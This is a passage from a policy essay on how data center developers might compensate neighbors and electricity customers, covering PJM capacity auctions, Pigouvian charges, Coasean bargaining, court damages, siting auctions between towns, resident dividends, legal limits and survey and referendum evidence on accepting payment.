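On October 29, PJM (2026) announced an amended plan meant to charge the large customers whose demand is causing the shortage. The auction had not paid for any plants by early December 2026. Bidding would open on March 1, 2027, and PJM would name the winners on May 10, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (2026).

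PJM's backstop procurement may also turn out to be very small. PJM first wanted to buy about 6,800 megawatts, but analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think it could need as little as 630, because utilities have lowered their forecasts of large customers' demand (Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026)). At the original price limit of $555 per megawatt-day, that would cut the maximum cost from about $1.4 billion a year to $130 million.

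Lower forecasts benefit anyone who would have had to pay for the new plants. But they suggest that July's auction, which relied on the higher forecasts, may have charged customers for a shortage that mostly did not exist.

Even a successful special auction would leave data centers' demand in the ordinary auction. Bowring wants to remove it completely. Data centers that can't bring their own power would buy capacity in separate auctions, under 15-year contracts, and other customers would pay what they would have paid without the data centers. Of these proposals, this comes closest to charging data centers for the $365 million in the example.

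### The White House pledge

On March 4, 2026, seven large technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for the power plants and grid equipment their data centers need. A company that keeps this promise would cover the $70 million plant and line in the first example.

But Bowring says that companies cannot keep the pledge under PJM's current rules, because a data center that buys capacity in the ordinary auction raises the price for everyone else, no matter how willing it is to pay. The pledge is also voluntary, and four months after the companies signed it, PJM's auction again reached the price cap. By late 2026, the pledge's main visible result was to give federal officials a standard to cite when they pressed PJM to change its rules.

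### Paying the people who pay the bills

Higher bills are the easiest of the local harms to price. A household that pays $94 more loses $94, whereas compensating for noise requires estimating how far it carries and how much money residents would accept for lost sleep. Utilities already have a meter at every data center and an account for every customer, so they can charge data centers and credit other customers without a new agency.

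Regulators still have to estimate what bills would have been without the data center and decide whether to compensate customers for increases that come only from higher demand. Customers have a weaker claim to compensation for these increases than for the costs of serving data centers that were forecast but never opened. Even so, a state may decide that its residents should not pay more so that AI companies can expand.

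Either way, paying the host town doesn't compensate most of the people whose bills rise. Suppose the region in the auction example has 50 million people, 20,000 of whom live in the town that hosts the campus. If everyone bears an equal share of the extra $365 million a year, the town's residents pay $146,000 of it. A developer who gave the town $10 million a year would cover its residents' higher bills almost 70 times over, but people elsewhere in the region would still pay almost all of the $365 million.

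A state tax has a similar problem because it doesn't compensate customers in other states. Virginia expects a new tax on data centers' electricity use to raise $600 million a year, according to Schmidt, who suggests spending it on the grid. That could help Virginians, but people in Ohio and New Jersey pay the same regional capacity price and would get none of the money. To compensate them, data centers would have to be charged through the regional market or through the rates of those customers' own utilities.

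## Ways to set the payment by bargaining, charges or auction

No meter can measure how much a data center's hum bothers a family, so someone has to put a price on the noise before the company can pay for it. Officials can estimate the price, the company and its neighbors can negotiate it, a judge can set it, or towns can name their own prices in an auction.

### Charging by the decibel, gallon or ton

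The British economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that governments should tax a harmful activity by the amount of harm it does to other people. A taxed company will reduce the harm whenever that costs less than paying the tax. A government could charge a data center for each decibel-hour of noise (one extra decibel for one hour), each gallon of water and each ton of pollution.

House prices give a rough starting point for noise. In road-traffic studies, each decibel lowers a home's price by about 0.55 percent, or $1,925 for a $350,000 house. At 5 percent interest, that is $96 a year. If a hundred such houses are within earshot, the charge per decibel-hour is:

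$1,925 × 5% × 100 houses ÷ 8,760 hours = $1.10

A company whose data center made all hundred houses 10 decibels noisier, day and night, would pay about $96,000 a year. Quieter fans that cut the increase to 5 decibels would save it $48,000 a year, so they would be worth installing if they cost less than about $960,000. The company would also have a reason to build where fewer people live, since the charge would be a tenth as much with only ten houses within earshot.

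Officials can set a charge without knowing what quieter fans cost, because the company can work that out, but they need to know how much harm each unit of electricity, water or noise does. That harm varies by place and time. In Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues' data, air pollution damage per megawatt-hour is more than four times as high in the dirtiest region as in the cleanest, so a uniform charge would be too low in one or too high in the other. A water charge would have to be higher on hot afternoons. And if the noise charge used A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low-pitched sound, a company could cut its bill by replacing a whine with a rumble that keeps more people awake.

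A Pigouvian charge doesn't compensate anyone by itself. The company has the same incentive to reduce the harm whether the government sends the money to the neighbors or spends it on roads. Paying whoever lives near the site can even add to the harm, because compensation may distort people's choices about where to live (Minehart and Neeman 2002, *Effective Siting of Waste Treatment Facilities*). A builder could put 200 new houses beside a data center and sell them at full price if the buyers would get a yearly payment for the noise. To avoid this, the government could pay the people who lived there before the data center was announced, and keep paying them even if they move away.

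### Bargaining from a clear right

The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that a tax may be unnecessary if the law clearly defines each side's rights and the two sides can bargain cheaply. Suppose $2 million of quieter fans would eliminate the hum, which each of the hundred households would accept for $30,000. The fans will be installed whichever side the law favors, and the law decides only who pays for them. If the households have a right to quiet, the company will buy the fans, because paying the households would cost $3 million. If the company has a right to make noise, the households can pay for the fans at $20,000 each, which is less than the noise costs them.

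This assumes that the households can afford the fans. If each could raise only $5,000, like the retired couple beside the chillers, the noise would continue, so the outcome depends heavily on who starts out with the right.

Neighbors may have no practical way to claim a payment. Axios reports that only municipalities can write noise rules in Texas. People near a bitcoin-mining data center in an unincorporated area south of Granbury therefore sought a vote on forming their own town.

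Bargaining also gets harder as the number of neighbors grows. Suppose the company needs all hundred households to sign, and each has a 99 percent chance of accepting a fair offer, independently of the others. The chance that all accept is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. If each household's chance is 95 percent, the chance that all accept falls to less than 1 percent. Some households may also hold out for far more than $30,000.

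If the company has the right to make noise, the neighbors have to pay for the fans if they want them. Each household would like the others to pay, since it will enjoy the quiet whether or not it contributes. The neighbors may therefore never raise the $2 million, even though the fans are worth $3 million to them.

Secrecy makes it harder still to get a good price, because a council that doesn't know who it is dealing with can hardly guess how much the other side would pay. The city council in Columbus, Ohio, approved a 15-year property tax abatement worth about $54 million for Magellan Enterprises in exchange for 20 permanent jobs. Months later the city learned that Magellan was Google, according to Progress and Poverty's *Don’t Reject Data Centers. Negotiate Harder*. Developers understandably have reason to hide their names, since landowners ask for more when they know a rich company is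 buying.

### Damages set by a court

A court can end the deadlock by setting the price itself, as the New York Court of Appeals did in *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970). Seven landowners near Albany had sued a cement plant over its dirt, smoke and vibration. Under New York's existing rule, a court had to stop any nuisance that did substantial damage, even if stopping it cost far more than the damage. In an earlier case, the court had ruled against a pulp mill worth more than $1 million because it did about $100 of damage a year to one farm.

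The trial court had put the seven landowners' permanent losses at $185,000, or about $26,000 each. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. The Court of Appeals ordered an injunction that would end once the company paid permanent damages, and let the trial court recalculate the amount.

The old rule would have given the landowners great bargaining power. Even a $10 million settlement would have been cheaper for the company than losing the plant, and the judges recognized that the threat of closure would put pressure on it to pay. Lawyers call the old protection a property rule because nobody could take the landowners' right without their agreement. The new one is a liability rule, under which the company can take the right if it pays a price set by the court. A liability rule prevents holdouts, but it means landowners can no longer refuse to give up their right.

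Judge Jasen, who dissented, called this "licensing a continuing wrong." He argued that the company would have no incentive to reduce the dust once it had paid, and wanted to give it 18 months to fix the problem or stop. The majority thought the risk of paying damages would encourage cement companies to look for better technology. Both arguments have some force. A company planning a new plant will try to avoid the damages, but one that has already paid them saves nothing by adding another filter. An annual charge that fell as the plant emitted less dust would preserve the incentive to cut emissions.

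The payment bought what the court called a servitude, a permanent right over the land, so later owners could not sue for the same harm. That is reasonable if those owners bought the land at a discount. For a data center, the court would need to specify how much noise the payment covers. Otherwise, the company could double the size of the site and claim it had already paid.

Lawsuits also leave many people out. The judgment in *Boomer* covered only the seven landowners who sued, and the court left the wider problem of air pollution to the government. A household that has lost $25,000 may have to pay more than that for a lawyer and an acoustics expert.

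### Contracts with the nearest households

A company can avoid much of this by signing contracts with the nearest households before it builds. In one kind, a property-value guarantee, the company promises owners that the data center will not reduce what they get for their homes. The guaranteed price is the home's appraised value before the first public news of the data center, adjusted for later price changes farther away, as in a difference-in-differences study. If that price is $330,000 and the owner sells for $315,000, the company pays the owner $15,000.

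A guarantee protects people who have to sell soon after the announcement, when prices near wind farms fell the most. But tenants and owners who stay get nothing, however loud the site is. The guarantee also gives the seller less reason to bargain. An owner who is sure of $330,000 loses nothing by selling to a cousin for $290,000, because the company pays the other $40,000. The contract can prevent this by letting the company match any offer and buy the house itself. Owners also need to know that the money will be there, because a subsidiary that owns nothing but the data center could go bankrupt.

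A buyout lets owners leave without looking for a buyer. Suppose the company pays $330,000 for the house and resells it for $315,000 to someone who minds the noise less. The company loses $15,000 plus fees, about what the guarantee would cost. Nobody has to estimate how much the owners dislike the noise, since the owners decide whether to take the offer. But the market price won't satisfy an owner whose sister lives next door, so a fair offer would include a premium and moving costs. Tenants may have to leave if their landlord sells.

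People who want to stay can sell a noise easement, which gives the company the right to make noise up to a stated level at their property. The county records the easement with the deed, so it binds later owners like the servitude in *Boomer*, but here the owner agrees to the price. The contract should limit both A-weighted and C-weighted levels and require a new payment if the company expands.

Easements probably work best alongside a strict noise limit that each owner can waive for a price. The limit makes clear that the neighbors start with the right to quiet. It also weakens holdouts, because the company can put up a sound wall or move some fans to protect the one owner who refuses, instead of giving up the site. But if the contracts are confidential, the first household to sign may get $5,000 and the last $100,000 for the same noise. A published offer to every household with the same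 predicted noise level would be fairer.

Companies can also compensate residents by improving their homes. The Environmental Law Institute's *If You Can't Take the Heat, Distribute It* (2025) suggests that data centers help pay for underground pipes and heat pumps that would warm nearby homes with heat from the servers. Such heat pumps can cut the energy needed to heat and cool a home by 25 to 50 percent. But connecting to a similar network in Whisper Valley, Texas, adds about $40,000 to the price of a new home. The system also works best where people need more heating than cooling, so it suits Minnesota better than Texas.

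The Institute likes that the benefit stays with the house, so later residents get it too, whereas a check goes to whoever lives there at the time. For owners, the difference is smaller than it looks, because buyers will pay more for a house with low heating bills, and much of the benefit therefore goes to whoever owned it when the pipes were installed. Tenants who pay their own heating bills may gain more, at least until the landlord raises the rent.

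### Auctions between towns

These contracts set a price at a site the company has already chosen. An auction could also help choose the site, by finding the town that minds a facility least. O'Hare (1977), in *Not On My Block You Don't*, argued that neighbors who expect no compensation will block useful projects at every site, so nobody builds them. He proposed an auction in which each community would bid the amount of compensation it wanted for hosting a facility.

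*A sealed-bid auction mechanism for siting noxious facilities* (Kunreuther and Kleindorfer, 1986) formalizes the idea. An earlier paper, *The Role of Compensation for Siting Noxious Facilities* (Kunreuther, Kleindorfer and Yaksick, 1985), gives the details. Each town submits a sealed bid for the payment it would need to host the facility. The lowest bidder hosts it and receives its own bid. Every other town pays its own bid divided by the number of other towns, so a town that exaggerates its harm has to pay more if it doesn't host.

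A cautious town that knows nothing about the others will choose the bid that makes its worst outcome as good as possible. It does this by making the loss from hosting equal to the loss from paying another town to host. With n towns, and no benefit to a town when another one hosts, the cautious bid satisfies:

bid − harm = −bid ÷ (n − 1)

bid = harm × (n − 1) ÷ n

With three towns, each therefore bids two-thirds of its harm. Suppose a facility would do $30 million of harm in Town A, $45 million in Town B and $60 million in Town C. They bid $20 million, $30 million and $40 million. Town A hosts the facility and receives $20 million. Town B pays $15 million and Town C pays $20 million, a total of $35 million.

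The auction picks the right town, Town A, but leaves it $10 million short of full compensation, even though the organizers have $15 million left over. They can't simply give Town A the extra money, because towns that expected a share of it would change their bids.

Every town in this example also ends up worse off than if nobody had built the facility, so all three would rather not take part. Kunreuther and colleagues calculate that a cautious town would join only if it gained at least its harm divided by n − 1 from having the facility somewhere else. That minimum is $15 million for Town A, $22.5 million for Town B and $30 million for Town C. Towns could gain that much from a hazardous waste facility if their own factories need somewhere to send waste. But people in Town C can use an AI model wherever its servers are, so they have little reason to pay Town A to host a data center.

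Minehart and Neeman proposed a rule under which no money is left over. The towns split a payment equal to the second-lowest bid, in proportion to how much waste each produces. If all three towns bid their true harm and produce equal amounts of waste, the second-lowest bid is $45 million and each town's share is $15 million. Town A, the host, receives $15 million from each of the other two, which exactly covers its $30 million harm.

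Towns still have some reason to bid too low under this rule. If Town B knew Town A's bid, it could bid $31 million and reduce its own share to about $10.3 million. But if it guessed wrong and bid $29 million, it would have to host the facility for $20 million and lose $25 million. Minehart and Neeman argue that this risk keeps bids close to the towns' true costs, especially when there are many towns.

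It makes more sense for a data center's developer to pay, because the developer makes the profit. Suppose the developer pays the lowest bidder the amount demanded by the second-lowest bidder. Town A hosts the data center and receives $45 million for $30 million of harm, a net gain of $15 million, while Towns B and C pay nothing.

Each town now does best by bidding the true amount of its harm, because its bid affects whether it hosts but not how much it is paid. If Town A asked for $50 million, it would lose the data center to Town B and miss out on the $15 million. If Town B bid $25 million to win, it would receive $30 million but suffer $45 million of harm.

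| Town | Harm from hosting | Host receives its own bid | Towns share the second-lowest bid | Developer pays the second-lowest bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (host) | $30 million | −$10 million | $0 | +$15 million |
| B | $45 million | −$15 million | −$15 million | $0 |
| C | $60 million | −$20 million | −$15 million | $0 |

The table shows each town's gain or loss after all payments. It assumes that towns bid cautiously under the rule that pays the host its own bid, and honestly under the other two rules.

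The auction can also allow for differences in building costs. Minehart and Neeman add each site's known building cost to the town's bid and choose the lowest total. If Town A needs a power line that costs $20 million more than at the other sites, its total rises from $30 million to $50 million. Town B hosts instead because its total is $45 million. The developer can pay Town B up to $50 million without spending more than it would have in Town A, and at that price Town B gains $5 million.

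The auction only works if the developer has several suitable sites. If it needs land beside one particular substation, the town there has no competitors and the two sides would have to bargain. Towns could also collude. If Towns B and C agreed to demand $100 million each, Town A's payment would rise from $45 million to $100 million, and Town A could reward them later. The developer would rather offer Town A $31 million privately than pay $45 million in an auction, so a state would probably have to require the auction.

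### Whether a town's bid measures the harm

A poor town may bid less than a rich one because it needs the money more, even if its residents mind the noise just as much. Suppose the same hum would reach the same number of households in two towns, and each household would accept $10,000 in the poor town but want $60,000 in the rich one. The auction would send the data center to the poor town.

In the developer-funded auction, the poor town would at least be paid the rich town's price, $60,000 a household. But the payment would drop to $12,000 if a second poor town joined and asked for that amount. A state could set a minimum payment based on measured losses and apply the same noise and pollution limits everywhere. That would prevent very low payments, though data centers could still cluster in poor towns. The present system may be no better for those towns. Minehart and Neeman cite evidence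 that developers of hazardous waste sites look for places where they expect little opposition, and these may just be places where people find it hard to organize.

Kunreuther and colleagues suggest a lottery to help poor towns that would struggle to pay another town. Each town submits a bid, and the organizers draw one town at random and publish its bid. The other towns can then raise their bids to avoid hosting, but their payments still depend on their first bids. A poor town can therefore bid low at first to keep its payment small, but if the organizers draw it, it can't raise its bid.

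An auction also treats a town as a single bidder with one set of interests. Kunreuther and colleagues deliberately leave disagreements within a town out of their model. Suppose the hundred nearest households would together lose $3 million and the rest of the town would gain $5 million from lower taxes. The council could offer to host the data center without payment and still count a net gain of $2 million for the town.

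In *The Data Center Paradox*, Costello (2026) worries about the opposite problem, that an active minority can defeat a project that a quieter majority wants, but acknowledges that the minority may be the people most affected. To protect both groups, a state could accept a town's bid only if most of the nearest households had agreed to a price for noise easements, and require the town to pay those households first. This would prevent the hundred households from losing $3 million without compensation, and stop angry residents of a single street from blocking the project by attending every meeting.

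Harm that crosses borders is harder to handle because Town A's bid won't include pollution that drifts into Town B, and Town B's people may care a lot about whether the data center goes to Town A or Town C. *Hazardous Facility Siting When Cost Information is Private* finds that workable rules exist even when each town has private information about its losses from every possible site. But the payments that get towns to report their losses honestly often conflict with common ideas of fair compensation.

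The Clarke mechanism, a standard method for getting people to state their preferences honestly, can produce odd payments. It taxes a town whose answers change which site is chosen. In a three-town example by Kunreuther and colleagues, the host gets nothing for its harm and the other two towns each pay a $9 tax. All three end up worse off than with no facility, and the organizers have to discard the tax money so that the towns still have a reason to answer honestly.

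The auction should probably exclude regional harms. A state or federal charge per ton could cover air pollution, and electricity rates could cover the cost of the grid, so towns would bid only on noise, views and traffic. *Facility Siting and Public Opposition*, a later book by O'Hare and co-authors, similarly proposes negotiated compensation for near neighbors and mostly leaves distant pollution to environmental regulation.

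The other difficulty is that many towns and states already compete for data centers by offering them money. When Virginia created its sales tax exemption in 2008, the state expected it to cost $1.54 million a year. According to Progress and Poverty, it cost $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025. Costello says studies usually find such tax breaks have little effect on where companies go, but politicians keep offering them because they don't want to seem hostile to jobs.

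In effect, these places are submitting negative bids. A council may expect tax revenue and growth to outweigh the harm for the town as a whole, even while the nearest houses lose value. An auction would not stop the subsidies unless the state banned them or counted them as part of the bid. If Town A asked for $30 million but also offered a $40 million tax abatement, it would be paying a net $10 million to host the data center.

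Towns may now have more bargaining power. Chandler, Arizona, unanimously rejected a $2.5 billion data center that would have paid $10.2 million a year in property tax. The developer had also promised 750 jobs paying at least $75,000 a year, closed-loop cooling, its own power supply and noise monitoring, but Progress and Poverty describes no promised payment to the nearest households. It calls the decision regrettable but argues that local governments should negotiate much harder.

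### Dividends and shares of revenue

With a dividend, nobody has to measure the harm, because everyone in a town or county gets the same amount. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that began with cryptocurrency and now also works on data centers, proposed one in September 2026. Sam Lyman, its head of research, explained the plan in Heatmap's *The Case for a Data Center Dividend* (2026). Counties would first spend data center taxes on schools, public safety and infrastructure, and could then distribute the rest as checks, property tax or utility bill credits, or scholarships. Lyman compares this with the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

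The proposal is easy to administer, but the money comes from taxes the company would owe anyway. It also divides the money equally among all residents, however much the data center harms them. If a county of 100,000 people had $20 million left over each year, everyone would get $200. At 5 percent interest, $200 a year forever is worth $4,000 today, or $10,000 for a household of 2.5 people. A household that needs $30,000 to accept the hum would get a third of that, the same as an unharmed household twenty miles away.

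Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, suggests much larger payments. In a passage that appears in ChinaTalk's *Blaming China for Datacenter NIMBYism Is Cope* (2026), Thompson considers a 1.6-gigawatt data center planned for the village of DeForest, Wisconsin, which has about 11,500 people. The operator might earn $3 billion a year in revenue. Paying every resident $10,000 a year would cost:

11,500 × $10,000 = $115 million a year

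$115 million ÷ $3 billion = 3.8% of revenue

For a household of 2.5 people, that is $25,000 a year, which is worth $500,000 at 5 percent interest. That sum is about 20 times the $25,200 in value that a $350,000 house within a mile of a large data center would lose, by Schlauch and Greenhill's estimate. It is also far more than developers have offered. One proposed giving residents of De Soto, Kansas, $1,000 each for 10 years as utility and property tax credits, according to CBS News' *Data center developer offers residents of Kansas town $1,000 each* (2026).

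A share of revenue has almost nothing to do with harm, however. If the price of computing fell and the operator's revenue halved, everyone in DeForest would get $5,000 instead of $10,000, although the fans would be just as loud. If the company installed quieter equipment, the payment would stay the same, so the dividend gives the company no reason to install it. The same 3.8 percent would pay each resident $100,000 in a village of 1,150 people and $1,000 in a city of 115,000. People outside the village would get nothing, even if they lived across the road from the site.

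An operator also has to consider its profit. If it kept 10 percent of its $3 billion in revenue as profit, the dividend would take $115 million of that $300 million. A company that uses a data center for its own products may have no separate revenue for it, so the town would have to rely on the company's accounting. A fixed annual charge of about $72,000 per megawatt of capacity would raise the same $115 million and be easier to check.

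A town could solve the problem of who gets the payments by paying the nearest households for their losses and dividing the rest equally among all its residents. The payments are large enough to do both, since the $3 million for the hundred households within earshot would be less than 3 percent of the first year's money.

### Legal limits on payments

American law makes it easier for a local government to demand payment for a project's harm than a share of its profits. Under the Supreme Court's decisions in *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994), conditions on a land-use permit have to address the project's effects and be roughly proportional to them. The Court applied this test to demands for money in *Koontz* (2013). In *Sheetz* (2024), it ruled that a fee isn't exempt from the test just because a legislature set it.

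A county with a good noise study could probably defend a $3 million compensation fund for the nearest households. A permit condition that took 3.8 percent of revenue would be much harder to defend, because the amount has little to do with noise, traffic or water use. Under state law, a fee that raises far more than the county's costs may also be a tax that the county has no power to impose, and courts in many states will strike down a rezoning that a council has in effect sold. A developer can still offer more than the law lets a county demand, which is one reason towns use community benefits agreements.

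In a comment on ChinaTalk's article, a reader warned that direct cash payments could break vote-buying laws when a data center is put to a vote. Federal law bans paying people to vote in any election with federal candidates on the ballot, and states have their own bans on buying votes. A company therefore can't pay only the people who vote yes, and paying council members for their votes is bribery.

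An offer to pay every resident if the data center opens, however they voted, is legally safer but may still be risky in some states, especially if the company announces it just before a referendum. Even a legal offer may look bad. Residents called an earlier $10,000 offer a bribe (Collins, 2026, *Trump says data centers should pay locals to get them on side*).

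## Surveys and votes on accepting payment

Offering residents money can make them less willing to host an unwanted facility. The best-known evidence is a Swiss survey about storing nuclear waste, which the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). However, South Korean towns competed in a binding vote to host the same kind of waste in return for state money.

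### When an offer lowers support

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of a small Swiss town in 1993, while the authorities were considering a nuclear waste repository nearby. They asked whether residents would accept the repository in a town meeting if federal experts had examined the site and the national parliament had decided to build there, and 50.8 percent said yes.

The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that parliament would pay every resident a fixed sum each year. Acceptance fell by about half, to 24.6 percent. The offers started at $2,175 a person. When interviewers raised them to as much as $8,700, only one person who had refused changed their mind. In a second survey, of 206 residents elsewhere, acceptance fell by a third, from 41.0 to 27.4 percent, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

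Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that many residents first saw hosting the waste as a civic duty, since it has to go somewhere. The offer led them to consider whether the money was worth the risk, and most thought it wasn't. Economists call this crowding-out. Suppose a resident would otherwise want $10,000 a year to bear the risk but accepts it for nothing out of duty. If an offer of $6,000 removes the sense of duty, the offer is $4,000 too low and the resident refuses. A large enough payment should still persuade residents, but $8,700 was evidently too little for most.

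The economist Bolle, writing later about crowding-out, lists similar results from other settings. Many blood donors stopped giving after payment began, and parents picked up their children even later once Israeli kindergartens began fining them for lateness. These examples make the Swiss result more believable, but they don't show how often crowding-out would happen when a company wants to build something.

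The design of the Swiss survey may also have exaggerated the effect. The same people answered both questions, and someone who has just offered to do a duty for free may not want to look as if they can be bought. Putting each question to a separate group would have avoided this. Some residents may also have taken a large payment as a sign of danger, although few said so when the researchers asked. In a 1990 study of Nevada residents by Kunreuther and Easterling, yearly tax rebates of $1,000 to $5,000 hardly raised or lowered support for a nuclear waste repository.

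Crowding-out is probably a smaller problem for data centers, because few people feel a duty to host a company's servers. Support is already so low that there is little civic-minded support to lose. But an offer can still offend people, as when residents called a $10,000 payment a bribe.

### The Korean towns that voted yes

South Korea's government spent about two decades failing to find a site for a nuclear waste repository. In 2003, the head of Buan county volunteered the county as a site without his residents' agreement. The state promised the county money, but 92 percent voted no in a poll that residents organized, and the plan collapsed.

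In 2005 the South Korean government instead had towns compete to host the nuclear waste repository. A mayor could apply once the local council agreed, and a committee assessed whether the site was suitable. Each candidate town then held a vote, and the town with the highest share in favor would get the repository, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *South Korean nuclear waste dump vote*. The winner would also get a particle accelerator and 300 billion won, then about $288 million.

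Four municipalities voted on November 2, 2005, according to the National Election Commission's *Residents' Referendum*. Atomic Insights' *Gyeongju, South Korea wins competitive referendum for waste storage facility* reports that Gyeongju won with 89.5 percent in favor on a turnout of 70.8 percent. About 63 percent of all eligible voters therefore voted yes. Gunsan came second with 84.4 percent in favor.

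Gyeongju received a one-time payment of roughly $1,000 for each of its 270,000 or so residents. That is less than half the lowest yearly offer in the Swiss survey. Oneindia's *Historic Korean city wants future with nuclear dump* (2007) reports that residents also hoped for jobs and were frustrated by limits on building in a city full of ancient monuments.

The contest may have worked because voters in Gyeongju were deciding whether to let another town have the money, and a narrow majority would not have been enough to win. The four candidates had volunteered, so they were probably among the places most open to the idea, and Gyeongju already had a nuclear power plant. Public money for a whole city may also feel less like a bribe than a check does. Nobody can tell how much each factor mattered, but the Buan case suggests that money without a vote would have failed.

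A binding vote is better evidence than a survey because the voters have to live with the result. But it shows only whether a majority will accept a facility in return for a particular package. One in ten Gyeongju voters opposed the repository, and the result does not show how many of them lived beside the site.

Voters also have to guess whether the money will come. Gyeongju could no longer withhold its approval once it had voted. Twenty years later, its council was still demanding an annual support fee of 8.5 billion won that it says the government promised when choosing the site, according to Asia Business Daily's *Gyeongju City Council Issues Statement*.

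The Swiss project also went to binding votes, and voters in Nidwalden, the canton that includes the town, rejected it in 1995 and again in 2002. The bare majority in the town's survey was therefore a poor predictor of the outcome.

American votes on data centers provide little evidence about whether residents would accept payment. Most of the ballot measures came from petitions, usually to restrict data centers, and didn't offer residents a specific sum of money for accepting a specific project. Almost all the evidence on paying data center neighbors therefore comes from hypothetical questions.

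### Cash, bill credits and batteries

The form of a payment seems to matter a lot. *Heterogeneity in Public's Preferences for Wind and Solar Farms Development* (Dang, Badole and colleagues, 2025) describes a discrete choice experiment in the northeastern United States. People chose between invented projects with different features, which let researchers estimate how much each feature counted. Households were more favorable to wind and solar projects that came with subsidies on their electricity bills. A credit may not make up for a bad site, though. In Rhode Island, residents would pay $13 to $49 more a month to keep solar farms off farmland and forest.

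The largest effect reported for data centers comes from a survey by the Centre for Net Zero, the research arm of the British energy supplier Octopus Energy. Only 22 percent of people supported the ordinary arrangement, in which data centers connect as large users and other customers pay some of the cost of grid upgrades through their bills. Support was 43 percent if data centers had to accept being cut off first when power was short. It reached 67 percent, with 12 percent opposed, if developers paid for batteries in nearby homes and businesses in exchange for a faster connection. Shah's *Put Data Centers to Work* reports these figures secondhand and gives neither the number of people surveyed nor the exact questions.

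The free battery alone does not explain the rise in support from 22 to 67 percent. People who disliked the first option may have been objecting to higher bills, and the interruptible connection nearly doubled support without paying anyone. Octopus sells home energy equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

In focus groups for the same research, people were skeptical of cash but liked equipment they could see. One participant described the equipment as "Not corporate goodwill that can be withdrawn." The remark suggests distrust of companies more than dislike of money. The Rainey Center, a policy group, found similar distrust of the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. A majority of voters supported the pledge, but only 15 percent thought a voluntary commitment was enough, and 61 percent wanted Congress to make it law. People might therefore be more willing to accept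 a cash payment held by a bank in advance than a promise of cash.

In another poll, conducted in April 2026, 74 percent of registered voters supported requiring new data centers to offset their electricity use by weatherizing local homes and installing rooftop solar on them, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities. Rewiring America's *Voters are skeptical of data centers, but they support Homegrown Energy* (2026) reports that 63 percent of conservative Republicans supported the requirement.

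But 58 percent of the same voters opposed a data center in their area, so at least 32 percent must have backed the requirement while opposing a local data center. Someone who wants no data centers can still support making them more expensive, so the 74 percent figure doesn't measure how many people would drop their opposition in return for solar panels.

European polls have the same limitation. *Homes first, data centres last* (Palstra, 2026) reports a YouGov survey that a campaign group commissioned in seven countries. In each country, between 54 and 86 percent of people agreed that technology companies should pay any extra household energy costs that a data center creates. AlgorithmWatch's *Summary of data centre polling in Europe, October 2025* (2025) reports an earlier poll in which 83 percent wanted data centers to contribute more than households to the cost of the grid. But people in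 that poll ranked willingness to pay as the least relevant reason to give anyone priority for energy. Many don't think that paying should entitle a company to get energy first.

People react strongly to even small increases in their own bills. In a poll described in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, a $10 monthly increase halved support for a local data center. At $25 a month, 48 percent of those who had been open to a project said they would oppose it, and at $50 almost 60 percent did.

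An increase of $10 a month is realistic. PJM's monitor attributes $94 per person in the July auction to data centers. That is almost $20 a month for a household of 2.5 people, or about $10 if businesses and data centers pay half. However, a town in PJM that rejects a data center will still pay most of that increase if the company builds elsewhere in the region. The poll question implies that saying yes causes the higher bill, which is mostly untrue for capacity prices.

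### The price of support

The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, is the most direct attempt to find a cash price. In June 2026 it surveyed more than 3,200 American adults, of whom 2,642 did not support a data center in their local area. The survey asked those 2,642 to imagine that a technology company was negotiating a one-time tax rebate for all local residents, and to state how large the rebate would have to be before they would be willing to say they supported the data center.

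The median answer was $10,000. If half of the non-supporters switched for that sum, total support would be about 59 percent of the public. But 22 percent of non-supporters wanted more than $1 million or would not accept any amount. If the median excludes them, a $10,000 rebate would win the support of only about half the public. Either way, a developer would have to pay everyone around $10,000 to have a reasonable chance in a vote.

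The institute estimates that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is more than four times the $53 million in house-price losses in the earlier example of a district around a hyperscale site. Some of the money would also go to people who already supported the project.

Poorer people asked for less, as one would expect if a given sum matters more to a poor household. The median request among non-supporters was $10,000 for those with household incomes under $75,000, $25,000 for those with $75,000 to $150,000, and $50,000 for those with more. This supports the worry that an auction would send data centers to poor towns. A developer who paid each town its asking price could win over a town of low earners for a fifth of what a rich town would cost.

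These figures are rough for several reasons. Supporting a data center is a stronger commitment than tolerating one, so some people would probably tolerate it for less. Others may have named a high figure because doing so had no consequences for them, or refused every sum as a protest. Most people probably also pictured a site somewhere in their area, and would want more if it were across the road.

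Voters are less supportive of data centers built closer to them. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* found that 35 to 37 percent of voters supported building data centers in the country, 25 to 26 percent in their local area, and fewer still on property near their homes. The ranges come from an experiment in which the question mentioned AI for some voters and not for others, which made almost no difference to local support.

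The same pollster found that local support was 51 percent in March 2025, about twice the level thirteen months later. A price that people named in 2025 could therefore be far too low now. *Public acceptance of data centers in South Korea* (Yang and Woo, 2026) describes a survey of about 1,000 people that estimates the compensation residents would accept and examines how benefits such as district heating and libraries affect acceptance. Surveys like this will need repeating if opinion keeps changing so fast.

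### Objections that money may not answer

Part of the opposition has little to do with costs that a company could repay. *What's in It for Me* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, reports that 41 percent of people still opposed a data center that would use no water and pass no costs to electricity customers, while 43 percent supported it. Data centers usually get much less support, so removing these harms probably helps a lot, but it leaves the public almost evenly split.

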